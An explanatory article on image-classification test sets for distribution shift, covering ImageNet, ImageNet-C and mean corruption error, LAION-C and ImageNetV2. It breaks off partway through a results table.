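# Image classification test sets for distribution shift: how they are built and what their licences allow

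## What a test set for distribution shift measures

Image classification means assigning a picture to one class, such as "tabby cat" or "canoe", from a fixed list. The program that does this, called a classifier, is now almost always a neural network. A training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters using a large collection of labelled pictures. Researchers then run the trained classifier on a separate labelled collection, the test set. Its top-1 accuracy is the share of test pictures for which its first choice of class matches the label.

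When the training and test pictures come from the same source, accuracy measures how well the classifier handles more pictures of the same kind. In use, it often has to classify pictures of a different kind. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets from real applications, describes hospitals that adopt a model built on other hospitals' patients and biologists who use an animal recogniser with new camera traps. Accuracy can drop sharply in such cases. A test set for distribution shift measures this drop under controlled conditions by changing the pictures while keeping the classes the same.

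### ImageNet-1k, the common ancestor

Most of these test sets reuse the classes or images of ImageNet-1k. The ImageNet project, which began publishing in 2009, aimed to collect web photographs illustrating the nouns in WordNet, a lexical database of English. ImageNet-1k is the subset the organisers chose for a yearly competition, and its class list has not changed since 2012. ImageNet restricts use of its database to non-commercial research and education. For ImageNet-1k, it lists 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers' paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), reports between 732 and 1,300 training images and exactly 50 validation images per class. Because the test labels are not public, "ImageNet accuracy" in a research paper normally means accuracy on the 50,000 validation images.

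The organisers gathered candidate images by typing class names into image search engines. For "whippet" they also tried "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and they translated queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then read a definition of the class and picked the images that contained the object. The organisers kept an image if a convincing majority of workers picked it.

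Even within ImageNet-1k, the training and validation images differ. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that the organisers collected the validation images up to three years later, and the same procedure gave different results. The training images for "canoe" mostly show canoes, while the validation images all show kayaks. Of the 50 validation images for "planetarium", 34 show the same building in Buenos Aires. Two collections never match perfectly, so it matters how they differ.

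### What can change

Write x for an image and y for its label. A dataset is a sample from a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of each pairing of image and label. Distribution shift means that the joint distribution behind the training data differs from the one behind the test data. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

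Each kind of shift changes one factor and holds its partner fixed.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of images, P(x), changes while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, a test set may have more photos of dogs in fog than the training set, but their correct label is still "dog". Nearly every test set built from ImageNet is designed to test this case.

In *label shift*, or prior probability shift, the class frequencies P(y) change while P(x | y) stays the same. Accuracy can then fall even if no image is harder to classify. For example, a classifier that gets 95% of cats and 75% of dogs right scores 85% on equal numbers of each, but 77% when 90% of the images are dogs. This matters because several ImageNet variants cover only 200 of the 1,000 classes, and a fair comparison needs the original validation images of those same 200.

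In *concept shift*, the meaning of a label changes, and P(y | x) changes with it. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes this as a change in class boundaries and adds that no learner can be robust to arbitrary changes of this kind. In ImageNet, for example, the "laptop" and "notebook" classes once named different machines but now name the same one. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, yet the pictures in that class show sunglasses. The clearest measurement is for the canoe class, on which Kisel and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with the text of each class name. It recognised 48% of the "canoe" validation images under the name "canoe" and 100% under the name "kayak". The model and pictures were the same in both runs, so the 52-point difference came entirely from the label's meaning.

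Real test sets usually mix these changes. Koh and colleagues treat a dataset as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals or regions, each with its own distribution and weight. Domain generalisation means testing on domains absent from training, such as a new hospital, while subpopulation shift means testing on familiar domains in new proportions. Performance under subpopulation shift is usually measured by the worst score over the domains.

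The vocabulary is not settled either. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "concept shift" for the arrival of new classes, which differs from a change in the meaning of an existing class.

All these definitions compare a test set with a particular training set. Whether test images are "out-of-distribution" (OOD), meaning drawn from a different distribution than the training data, therefore depends on the training set too. Blur was unfamiliar to a model trained only on ImageNet. But in *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures in LAION-400M, a training set of images from the web. For a model trained on such data, a test set of blurred photographs may hardly be a shift.

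### Natural and synthetic shifts

The most common way to sort the test sets is by how their images were produced. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), which evaluates 204 models under 213 test conditions, calls a shift *natural* if the dataset relies only on unmodified images and *synthetic* if someone modified existing images specifically to test robustness. Its synthetic shifts consist of 38 corruptions (noise, blur, simulated weather, JPEG compression and the like), images repainted in another style, and adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes computed to make a model err.

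Their definition of "synthetic" covers only altered images. Later work also includes images that a computer creates from scratch. *CNS-Bench* (2025) lists benchmarks of images that people collected, corrupted images, images made with rendering software, and images generated by text-to-image models. In this wider sense, a shift is synthetic whenever a computer altered, rendered or generated the test images.

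Taori and colleagues divide natural shifts into three kinds.

- **Consistency shifts** compare neighbouring frames of a video. The frames look alike to a person, but a classifier may name the object correctly in one and wrongly in the next. The test takes an "anchor" frame and up to ten frames on either side, and scores the classifier on whichever frame it handles worst.
- **Dataset shifts** come from collecting images in a different manner for a compatible set of classes. ImageNetV2, a repetition of the original collection process, belongs here, and so does ObjectNet, a set of objects in varied scenes that shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
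- **Adversarially filtered shifts** come from keeping only the images that a chosen model gets wrong. The example is ImageNet-A.

Synthetic and natural shifts have opposite strengths. A researcher can apply a synthetic shift to any image, set its strength, and know exactly what changed. In a natural shift, lighting, viewpoint, camera and choice of object may all change together, so a researcher cannot know exactly what changed or which change caused a drop in accuracy. However, Koh and colleagues argue that clean, isolated shifts, while useful for analysis, do not generally resemble what a deployed model meets. Whether success on one kind of shift predicts success on the other is a disputed empirical question.

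Whether a shift counts as natural or synthetic also depends on a picture's history, not its appearance. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues searched Flickr for ImageNet class names plus the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 blurred photographs for *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020). These count as natural, while a sharp photograph that a program has blurred counts as synthetic, even though a viewer might not be able to tell the two apart.

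ImageNet-A is hard to fit to the definition for a different reason. Its photographs are real and unmodified, but no camera or website would produce the same mix of them. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) kept only photographs that ResNet-50, a widely used neural network, misclassified, and then chose clear ones by hand. For the dragonfly class, they downloaded 81,413 photographs and kept 80.

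ImageNet-R holds 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, toys, embroidery and tattoos. Its makers call them "naturally occurring" because people had put them on the web for their own reasons. The original ImageNet's instructions asked for "photos only", so the shift is large and easy to describe. The search terms for ImageNet-R included "graphics" and "video game", so a computer may well have rendered some of the pictures. Those would still count as natural under the definition, because nobody made them to test a classifier.

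ImageNet-D is classed as a synthetic test set but looks like a natural one. In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text, to produce realistic scenes such as a backpack in a wheat field. They kept the pictures that several classifiers got wrong, had people check them, and ended with 4,835 images in 113 classes. Before that selection, CLIP, the model family that OpenCLIP reproduces, scored about 94% or better on the full pool, higher than on ImageNet itself. Most of the difficulty therefore came from the filter, as in ImageNet-A, and in this respect the two sets resemble each other more than they resemble the other sets in their categories.

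*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) still groups ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch (sketches of the 1,000 classes), ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R as natural shifts. An average over the four combines a repeat of the original data collection (ImageNetV2), two changes of style (ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R) and a filtered set of images (ImageNet-A).

### Familiar classes and unknown ones

A second research field, OOD detection, also uses the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD), and its test sets are easy to confuse with the ones above. *Robustness* is the ability to label a known class correctly in an unfamiliar picture. *OOD detection* is the ability to recognise that a picture shows something outside the class list and decline to label it. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates detection with a bicycle that a system has no class for, and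 robustness with a system that meets its usual classes at night. Formally, robustness tests keep the same set of labels, while detection tests bring in labels from outside it (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2021). ImageNet-O, the companion to ImageNet-A, is a test set for detection.

The two kinds of test also differ in how they are scored. A robustness test reports accuracy, while a detection test reports how well some measure of the model's confidence separates known classes from unknown ones, since accuracy cannot be calculated on the unknown images.

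When a system is badly specified, it can be unclear whether it should classify a picture or reject it. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for out-of-distribution detectors, counts the images of ImageNet-C (corrupted validation images), ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2 as in-distribution, so a detector that rejects a cartoon of a dog has made a mistake. Detectors tend to make this mistake. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that, at comparable distances from the ordinary ImageNet images, modern detectors reacted more strongly to ImageNet-R's change of style than to pictures of new classes. Yang and colleagues allow for exceptions: a system that reads medical scans may do well to refuse any image unlike its training data, even if the disease is one of its classes. For general photographs, a classifier is usually expected to cope with the change of style.

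### What to ask of any set

A score on one of these sets is hard to interpret without knowing where the images came from, who or what selected them, and who checked the labels. These details differ a good deal among four sets already mentioned.

| Set | Where the images came from | Who or what selected them | Who checked the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k validation | Flickr and other search engines | Mechanical Turk workers, by majority | The same workers |
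| ImageNet-A | iNaturalist, Flickr, DuckDuckGo and other sites | ResNet-50 models, then graduate students | Graduate students |
| ImageNet-R | Mainly Flickr, plus existing line drawings | Search terms for styles, then Mechanical Turk workers | Workers, then graduate students |
| ImageNet-D | Stable Diffusion | Four models that all failed | Graduate students, then Mechanical Turk workers |

The source of a test set's images affects whether a model has already trained on similar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training on about a billion Instagram images could improve performance on ImageNet-R, and noted that Instagram contains renditions, which ImageNet excludes. Such a gain may reflect familiarity with renditions more than an ability to generalise.

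The way images are selected can determine part of the result in advance. ResNet-50 does badly on ImageNet-A because the makers removed the images it classified correctly. Human selection also has an effect. ImageNet's test images tend to be simple, clear close-ups, which is roughly what one would expect from a rule that keeps any image most workers recognise at once.

Label errors limit how high even an ideal classifier can score. Taori and colleagues concentrated on natural sets whose labels people had thoroughly reviewed, so that an ideal classifier would show no substantial gap between the old test set and the new. ImageNet's organisers had reason to think their labels were accurate, since they checked 1,500 test images by hand and found only 5 errors. Later audits found more problems. Kisel and colleagues pooled several relabelling studies and looked at the images on which every study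 that had reviewed them agreed, which made up a third of the validation set. The original label was correct for nearly 94% of these images. The rest had a wrong label, were ambiguous or needed more than one label.

Part of the discrepancy probably comes from the question the workers answered. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) stresses that workers only confirmed or rejected one proposed label and never chose among classes. A worker who sees a ferret-like animal under the heading "black-footed ferret" will tend to say yes. An expert who checked the 50 validation images of that class for Kisel and colleagues found that one showed a black-footed ferret and most of the others showed domestic ferrets. More than a fifth of the images that Tsipras and colleagues examined contained objects from two or more ImageNet classes. Models scored roughly 10%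 lower on these images, but the gap almost disappeared when any object in the image counted as a correct answer. ImageNet-C is computed from the validation images and keeps all their labels.

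## Corruptions computed from existing images

Researchers can build a shifted test set without collecting new photographs by corrupting the images in an existing set. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, did this with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and called the result ImageNet-C. Each corruption is a program that imitates one kind of flaw, such as sensor noise or an out-of-focus lens. The corrupted images keep their original labels, so nobody has to label them again.

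### What ImageNet-C contains

The set has 15 corruptions in four families, each at five severities. That makes 75 altered copies of the 50,000-image validation set, or 3,750,000 images.

| Family | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | A lens out of focus, a frosted window, a camera moving sideways or towards the object |
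| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snowfall, ice on the lens, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Flat or harsh lighting, local stretching, enlargement of a small image, lossy storage |

Hendrycks and Dietterich added one extra corruption per family for validation: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation. Researchers can tune a method on these four and keep the other 15 for the final test. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) draws its test images from all 19, so its averages are not comparable with averages over the standard 15.

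Sources report different licences for the released files. According to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, the images are 224 × 224 pixels, so anyone testing a model that takes larger inputs has to enlarge these images first.

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved their corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has some compression damage. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that the released files are significantly harder than the same corruptions computed in memory, apparently because of the compression artefacts. Taori and colleagues therefore count the two versions separately, so their list of 38 corruptions contains 20 different ones, 18 of which appear in both versions. The project's instructions, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, strongly recommend using the released files so that everyone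 tests on the same images.

### Two corruptions step by step

Gaussian noise is the simplest of the 15 corruptions. The program rescales the pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1, then adds a separate random number to each colour value of each pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. It clips the results to 0–1 and scales them back. The only setting is c. YAMLE, a software library that includes a copy of the ImageNet-C code, lists c = 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.18 for the five severities of the small 64-pixel edition. For a mid-grey value of 128, about two thirds of the noisy values fall between 118 and 138 at severity 1, and between 82 and 174 at severity 5.

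Fog takes more work, because it has to look like clouds and not like grain. The program builds a cloud map with the diamond-square algorithm:

1. It starts from a coarse square grid of values.
2. It sets the centre of each square to the average of the four corners plus a random offset.
3. It fills the points between those centres in the same way, from their four nearest neighbours.
4. It halves the grid spacing, divides the size of the random offsets by a decay factor, and repeats until every point has a value.
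5. It rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, adds it to the photograph with a chosen weight, and brings the result back into the normal brightness range.

A map 256 points wide is complete after eight rounds. Severity depends on the weight of the fog and on the decay factor. With a factor of 2, the offsets halve in each round, so the broad shapes dominate and the fog looks smooth. A smaller factor leaves more fine detail and makes the fog patchy. Each image gets its own map, which imitates the variation of real fog at a given density.

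### How much damage each severity does

Each corruption has its own settings, so the five severities are not equal steps on a common scale. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, a late 2026 paper on classifiers that base their predictions on named visual features, offers a rough way to compare them. It takes motion blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and fog from the released files, and adds six corruptions that ImageNet-C lacks, such as patches of dust and lost scan lines. It matches their strengths using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the average pixel error with the full brightness range. Severity 1 is near 25 decibels and severity 5 near 12 to 14, which means a typical pixel is off by about 6% of the brightness range at severity 1 and 20–25% at severity 5.

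At that strength, the label may no longer be correct. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a model's internal representation of an image, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025), which tests whether models that take images and text can estimate their own certainty, drops motion blur and zoom blur because they may change the meaning of an image. If nobody can see the dog, "dog" is not really the correct answer, and the test is no longer a pure covariate shift. An average over all five severities therefore includes some images that even an ideal classifier would get wrong.

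### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich did not simply average the error rates. They divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. Let E(s, c) be the share of images that a model misclassifies under corruption c at severity s, and let A(s, c) be the same share for AlexNet. The corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)]

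and the *mean corruption error*, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values of CE(c), written as a percentage. Lower is better.

Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of images with Gaussian noise, and ResNet-50 misclassifies about 70.9%. ResNet-50's corruption error (CE) for Gaussian noise is therefore 70.9 / 88.6 = 0.80, or 80%. For JPEG compression, the error rates are 60.7% and about 46.7%, which gives a CE of 77%. ResNet-50's mean CE (mCE) over all 15 corruptions is 76.7%.

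That number is easy to misread as an error rate, but it is relative to AlexNet, which scores 100% by definition. SqueezeNet, a very small network, scores 104.4%. Multiplying ResNet-50's ratios by AlexNet's errors and averaging the results gives ResNet-50's plain error rate, about 61%. Dividing by AlexNet's errors also weights the corruptions unequally. AlexNet misclassifies 56.5% of the brightness images and 92.3% of those with impulse noise, so reducing a model's error by one percentage point lowers its CE by 1.8 points for brightness but only 1.1 for impulse noise.

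A model can also improve its mCE just by being a better classifier in general. The *relative* corruption error tries to remove this effect by subtracting each model's error on the clean images:

Relative CE(c) = [sum over s of (E(s, c) − E(clean))] / [sum over s of (A(s, c) − A(clean))]

The clean error is 23.9% for ResNet-50 and 43.5% for AlexNet. Gaussian noise raises the error by an average of 70.9 − 23.9 = 47.0 points for ResNet-50 and 88.6 − 43.5 = 45.1 points for AlexNet, so ResNet-50's relative CE is 104%. ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on noisy images, but the noise raises its error slightly more. Under JPEG compression, its relative CE is 132%.

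Averaged over the 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 has a relative mCE of 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two networks and that general accuracy explained most of the improvement in mCE. However, DenseNet-121, whose layers reuse the outputs of all earlier ones, had a clean error of 25.6%, higher than ResNet-50's, but a lower mCE (73.4%) and a lower relative mCE (92.8%).

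The relative measure is also flawed because it favours models that already have high error on clean images. A classifier that guessed at random would do equally badly on clean and corrupted images and score a perfect 0%. Readers need the clean error to interpret either measure.

### CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-P

CIFAR-10-C applies the same idea to CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32-pixel pictures in ten classes. Its 10,000 test images, each altered by 15 corruptions at five severities, make 750,000 images. The small pictures make it quick to run, but Hendrycks and Dietterich warn in the project's instructions that gains on CIFAR-10-C may be much less informative about gains on ImageNet-C. Researchers often run only part of it. In *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models*, Modi, Pathak and colleagues (2026) run only severity 5, the level that *SwordBench* excludes,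 to save computation.

ImageNet-P tests stability instead of accuracy. Each validation image becomes a short sequence of more than 30 frames in which the picture changes very slightly from frame to frame, for example by sliding sideways by a pixel, tilting or growing brighter. There are ten such perturbations. The *flip probability* is the share of neighbouring frame pairs between which the model's answer changes. A sequence of 31 frames has 30 such pairs, so three changes give 10%. In noise sequences the frames do not follow from one another, so each is compared with the clean first frame instead. The *mean flip rate* is the model's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, averaged over the perturbations. It is 58.0% for ResNet-50.

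The absolute numbers may be more informative. On sequences where the image gradually changes scale, ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. The measure uses no labels, so a model that gives the same wrong answer for every frame counts as perfectly stable.

### When training resembles the test

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C corruptions, since a model trained on them would look more robust than it is. They allowed training on other distortions, but the distinction is often unclear. Many training methods use *data augmentation*, which means randomly altering training images to make them more varied, and an augmentation can closely resemble a test corruption without copying it.

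*A simple way to make neural networks robust* reports that training on images with Gaussian or speckle noise of well-chosen strength raises robustness on ImageNet-C, where three of the 15 corruptions are noise. It also describes training a second network to find the noise that most misleads the classifier, then training the classifier against that noise. The leaderboard that Ecosyste.ms reproduces lists this method at an mCE of 63% for a ResNet-50. A combination of two broader augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, reached 53.6%, with an error of 24.2% on clean images, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-50.

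Such gains may not carry over to other corruptions. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* found that training with Gaussian noise made models significantly worse on severe fog and contrast. An average over 15 corruptions can hide this decline.

In 2021, Eric Mintun and co-authors tested whether augmentations do well on ImageNet-C because they resemble its corruptions. They used a trained network to turn each alteration of an image into a point in a feature space, and measured the distance from each test corruption to the nearest sample of a training augmentation. They used the nearest sample because a model can learn from a broad augmentation that only occasionally produces something like the test corruption. Test error tended to be lower when this distance was smaller. They then built ImageNet-C-bar from ten corruptions chosen to lie far from those of ImageNet-C,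 and therefore far from the augmentations that did well on it. Several recent augmentation methods lost much of their advantage on the new set. Resemblance probably explains a good part of the gain, though Li and colleagues go further and say the augmentations worked well only because they resembled the ImageNet-C corruptions.

Oğuzhan Fatih Kar and co-authors introduced ImageNet-3DCC in 2022 to make corruptions more realistic. The fog in ImageNet-C is as thick over a nearby dog as over a distant hill, whereas real fog hides distant objects more. In the standard optical model, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera is e^(−βd), where d is the distance and β the density of the fog; the fog's own colour supplies the rest. With β = 0.1 per metre, an object 2 metres away keeps 82% of its light and one 20 metres away keeps 14%. Kar and co-authors estimated the depth of each validation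 photograph with a neural network and used it to compute fog, blur from a moving camera, and focus on near or far objects. Errors in the estimated depth make these effects less realistic, for example by putting fog in the wrong place. Other corruptions in the set, such as video compression, need no depth.

### LAION-C and training data from the web

ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-3DCC were still designed for models trained on the fairly clean photographs of ImageNet. Web-scale training sets contain hundreds of millions of images that nobody selected for quality. Li and colleagues argue that a high ImageNet-C score no longer demonstrates generalisation in models trained on such data, because the models may have seen the same corruptions in training. (The same concern applies to test sets of drawings.) In June 2025 Li and colleagues released LAION-C, a set of six distortions intended not to occur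 in web images.

The argument depends on how common the old corruptions are in web data, and the evidence for that is limited. Li and colleagues found their examples in LAION-400M by searching for words like "blur", which shows that such pictures exist but not how often they occur. They also computed the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two image collections using the statistics of features extracted by a neural network. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C, which supports the claim that ImageNet-C is closer to web data but does not establish that it lies inside the training distribution. Their remaining evidence is that models perform worse on LAION-C, but it could be harder for reasons other than novelty.

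Zimmerli and colleagues argue the opposite, that noise, blur and weather effects are "typically absent" from standard training data. They tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images and measured how many pictures each model classified correctly before an alteration but wrongly after it. More training data helped only moderately on ImageNet-C and much more on the renditions in ImageNet-R, which they attribute to this absence. They did not count how often the effects occur in training data either. For JPEG compression, Li and colleagues surely have the better case, since JPEG is the web's ordinary image format. *Know What You do Not Know* assumes this. The question is open for impulse noise or dense artificial fog.

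ImageNet-C is still a useful test. Zimmerli and colleagues compared four large CLIP models with different training data, and none was immune to the corruptions. The corruptions turned between 5.4% and 10.4% of the models' correct answers into wrong ones at severity 1, and between 29.6% and 51.6% at severity 5.

### The six distortions

For LAION-C, Li and colleagues grouped ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat, chair and tool. (The number of source classes is 285 in the paper's text but 200 in its datasheet.) They drew 500 validation images at random for each broad class and removed by hand any that did not clearly fit just one. The finished set uses 273 images per broad class, or 4,368 in all. Each appears under six distortions at five levels, which makes 131,040 images (4,368 × 6 × 5). The table gives the settings at the lowest and highest levels, and the top-1 accuracy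 of the best person and the best of 18 models, averaged over all five levels.

| Distortion | What the program does | Level 1 to level 5 | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another photograph of similar colour | Tile size 4 to 28 | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short, bent vertical strokes | 224 to 60 columns of strokes | 55.3% | 58.2% |
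| Glitched | Shifts random regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 to 20 regions | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens the cells of a 14 × 14 grid | Change of 50 to 150–255 brightness steps | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with squares, circles and stars | 150 to 1,000 shapes | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | Pastes on small patches of other photographs | 100 to 1,200 patches | 35.7% | 53.4% |

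The number in the mosaic setting must be the tile size, as in the heading of the paper's settings table. The paper's description defines it as the number of tiles along each side of the grid, but a higher number would then preserve more of the picture, and accuracy falls as the number rises.

### People against models

The human scores come from a laboratory experiment in which 19 students classified a total of 11,400 images. The students sat in a darkened cabin, saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They practised on distortions that did not appear in the test, and earned a small bonus for each block of trials in which they passed a set accuracy.

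Averaged over the six distortions, the best human results were 55.2% and the average human results were 47.0%. The best model, a large version of EVA, reached 67.5%. A ViT-H model trained on two billion LAION images reached 57.3%, and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet reached 19.9%. Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2% on a subset of 48,000 images. All of these models are at least two years old, so their scores are a baseline rather than the current state of the art.

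Li and colleagues describe a change from people outperforming models to models matching or beating the best people. Models clearly beat people on the three distortions that cover the object or change its brightness, and roughly match them on the other three. The comparison is uneven, because people had 2.5 seconds and the models had no such limit. The trial design also implies that each participant saw only two of the six distortions, so "the best person" for each distortion is the best of about six people, and a different person each time.

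The models may not be recognising the objects, either. At the highest level, the stickers hide about 92% of the object, and some models still classify it correctly, probably from what remains of the background. Their mistakes also differ from people's. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means identical mistakes, agreement between models and people was at most about 0.45.

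LAION-C separates models that ImageNet-C ranks together, but most pairs of models come out in the same order on both sets. Across 40 models, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, which corresponds to 83% of pairs if ties are ignored.

### How long the distortions will stay unfamiliar

LAION-C is useful only as long as models have not trained on similar images. To check that its distorted images still held enough information to classify, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-H model on about 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions. Accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, from 69.8% to 96.8% on glitched images and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. It also rose on shapes and stickers, but the paper gives conflicting starting figures for those two. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%. The distortions are therefore learnable, and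 a model trained on many such images would score much higher on LAION-C without becoming better at handling unexpected inputs in general.

Models can be exposed to LAION-C's distortions during training even if nobody breaks the rules. Li and colleagues ask researchers not to train on the dataset, but its images and evaluation code are public. Effects similar to some of the distortions are also already on the web. Photo mosaics are a familiar kind of poster, and the glitch distortion was inspired by a free program for making glitch art. Li and colleagues aimed for distortions that were unlikely to occur in web data, but a collection of billions of images could still contain many examples.

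Familiarity can also come from the training method rather than the data. EVA and another model family, BEiT-v2, learn partly by filling in hidden patches of an image, which is similar to recognising an object partly covered by a sticker. Li and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the models' success on covered objects. The sticker scores support this explanation. The four models of this kind in the results table score between 34.6% and 53.4%, while those trained with CLIP's image-and-text method stay below 25%. On geometric shapes, however, the two BEiT-v2 models fall to about 12%, where guessing would give 6%, so filling in patches can't be the whole explanation.

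The six distortions will probably stay useful as tests for different lengths of time. The luminance checkerboard was nearly solved when the set came out, with a best score of 98.6%. Mosaics at the highest level may stay hard for a long time, but even the fine-tuned model got only 47.7% of them right, which suggests that much of the image information is gone. On distortions of intermediate difficulty, such as vertical lines and glitches at moderate strength, a low score can still mean that a model handles unfamiliar images badly. Even for these, a tester would first need to search the model's training data for similar pictures, which outsiders cannot do for most commercial models.

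Replacing the distortions with stranger ones would restore their novelty for a while, but each replacement would also make the test images less like anything a camera produces. That would make it harder to tell how well a good score predicts performance on real photographs, which is already disputed for ImageNet-C.

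## Real photographs: collected again, taken to order, or divided by origin

Unaltered photographs avoid the problem of test images that no camera would produce, but it is hard to find ones that differ from the training data and still have reliable labels. Researchers have mostly repeated the collection of an existing test set, paid people to take new pictures under instructions, or split a labelled collection by where or when its pictures were taken.

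### Repeating the collection of ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been comparing classifiers on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images for almost ten years, and some of the reported progress might have been specific to those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by collecting both test sets again. The new sets are known as ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1.

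ImageNetV2 was modelled on the ImageNet validation set because nearly all of that set's images came from one website, Flickr. The researchers searched Flickr for every WordNet synonym of each class and at first downloaded up to 100 images per class. They looked for pictures from July 2012 to July 2013, the year after the final release of ImageNet-1k. Pictures from the original period would have been a closer match, but ImageNet might already have used up the good ones. The researchers sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" order might depend on a model trained on ImageNet and so favour pictures that such models recognise. For classes with too few usable pictures, they added search words, a second year or translations. This produced 208,145 candidates.

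At least ten Mechanical Turk workers then saw each grid of 48 candidates for a class and ticked the images that showed it. An image's *selection frequency* is the share of workers who ticked it. Each grid also contained at least six original validation images, so Recht and colleagues could measure old and new images with the same workers.

Recht and colleagues could not reapply ImageNet's original rule for accepting an image, because ImageNet's organisers had not published the exact thresholds, and workers in 2018 might have judged differently anyway. They instead built three versions from the same pool, each with 10,000 images, ten per class. The table's last column compares average top-1 accuracy on each version with accuracy on the original validation set, whose images had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

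| Version | Ten images chosen for each class | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | A sample with the same spread of selection frequencies as the original images of that class | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | A sample of those with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | Those with the highest selection frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

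"ImageNetV2" normally refers to the MatchedFrequency version. Recht and colleagues sorted the original images of each class into five bins by selection frequency, then matched that distribution in the new images. If 40% of a class's original images fell between 0.6 and 0.8, they drew four of the ten new images from that bin. They did this class by class because selection frequencies differ a lot between classes. Workers ticked nearly every "African elephant" image, but many confused "nail", the metal fastener, with fingernails. Finally, the researchers checked every chosen image themselves and replaced mislabelled images and near-duplicates, which took 33 rounds.

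The three versions of ImageNetV2 use the same website, search terms and workers, and the researchers checked the labels in all of them. Yet average accuracy differs by about 14 points between the easiest and the hardest, roughly the whole range of accuracy among the neural networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and a few with similar accuracy. An ImageNetV2 score is therefore hard to interpret unless the version is stated. Each class has only ten images, so one image changes a class's accuracy by 10 points, which also makes the set a poor measure of accuracy on single classes.

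### CIFAR-10.1

CIFAR-10's images come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures filed under about 75,000 search words. Recht and colleagues found the word behind every CIFAR-10 image and chose new pictures filed under the same words, in nearly the same proportions. Matching the words mattered because the most common one in the "airplane" class is "stealth bomber", and a new set full of passenger jets would have been a different test. One researcher picked candidates according to the original labelling instructions, and another removed doubtful ones. The finished set has about 2,000 images.

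Both new test sets were harder for every model. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.1 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNetV2. These are scores of models from 2018 or earlier:

| Model | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| Best CIFAR-10 model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
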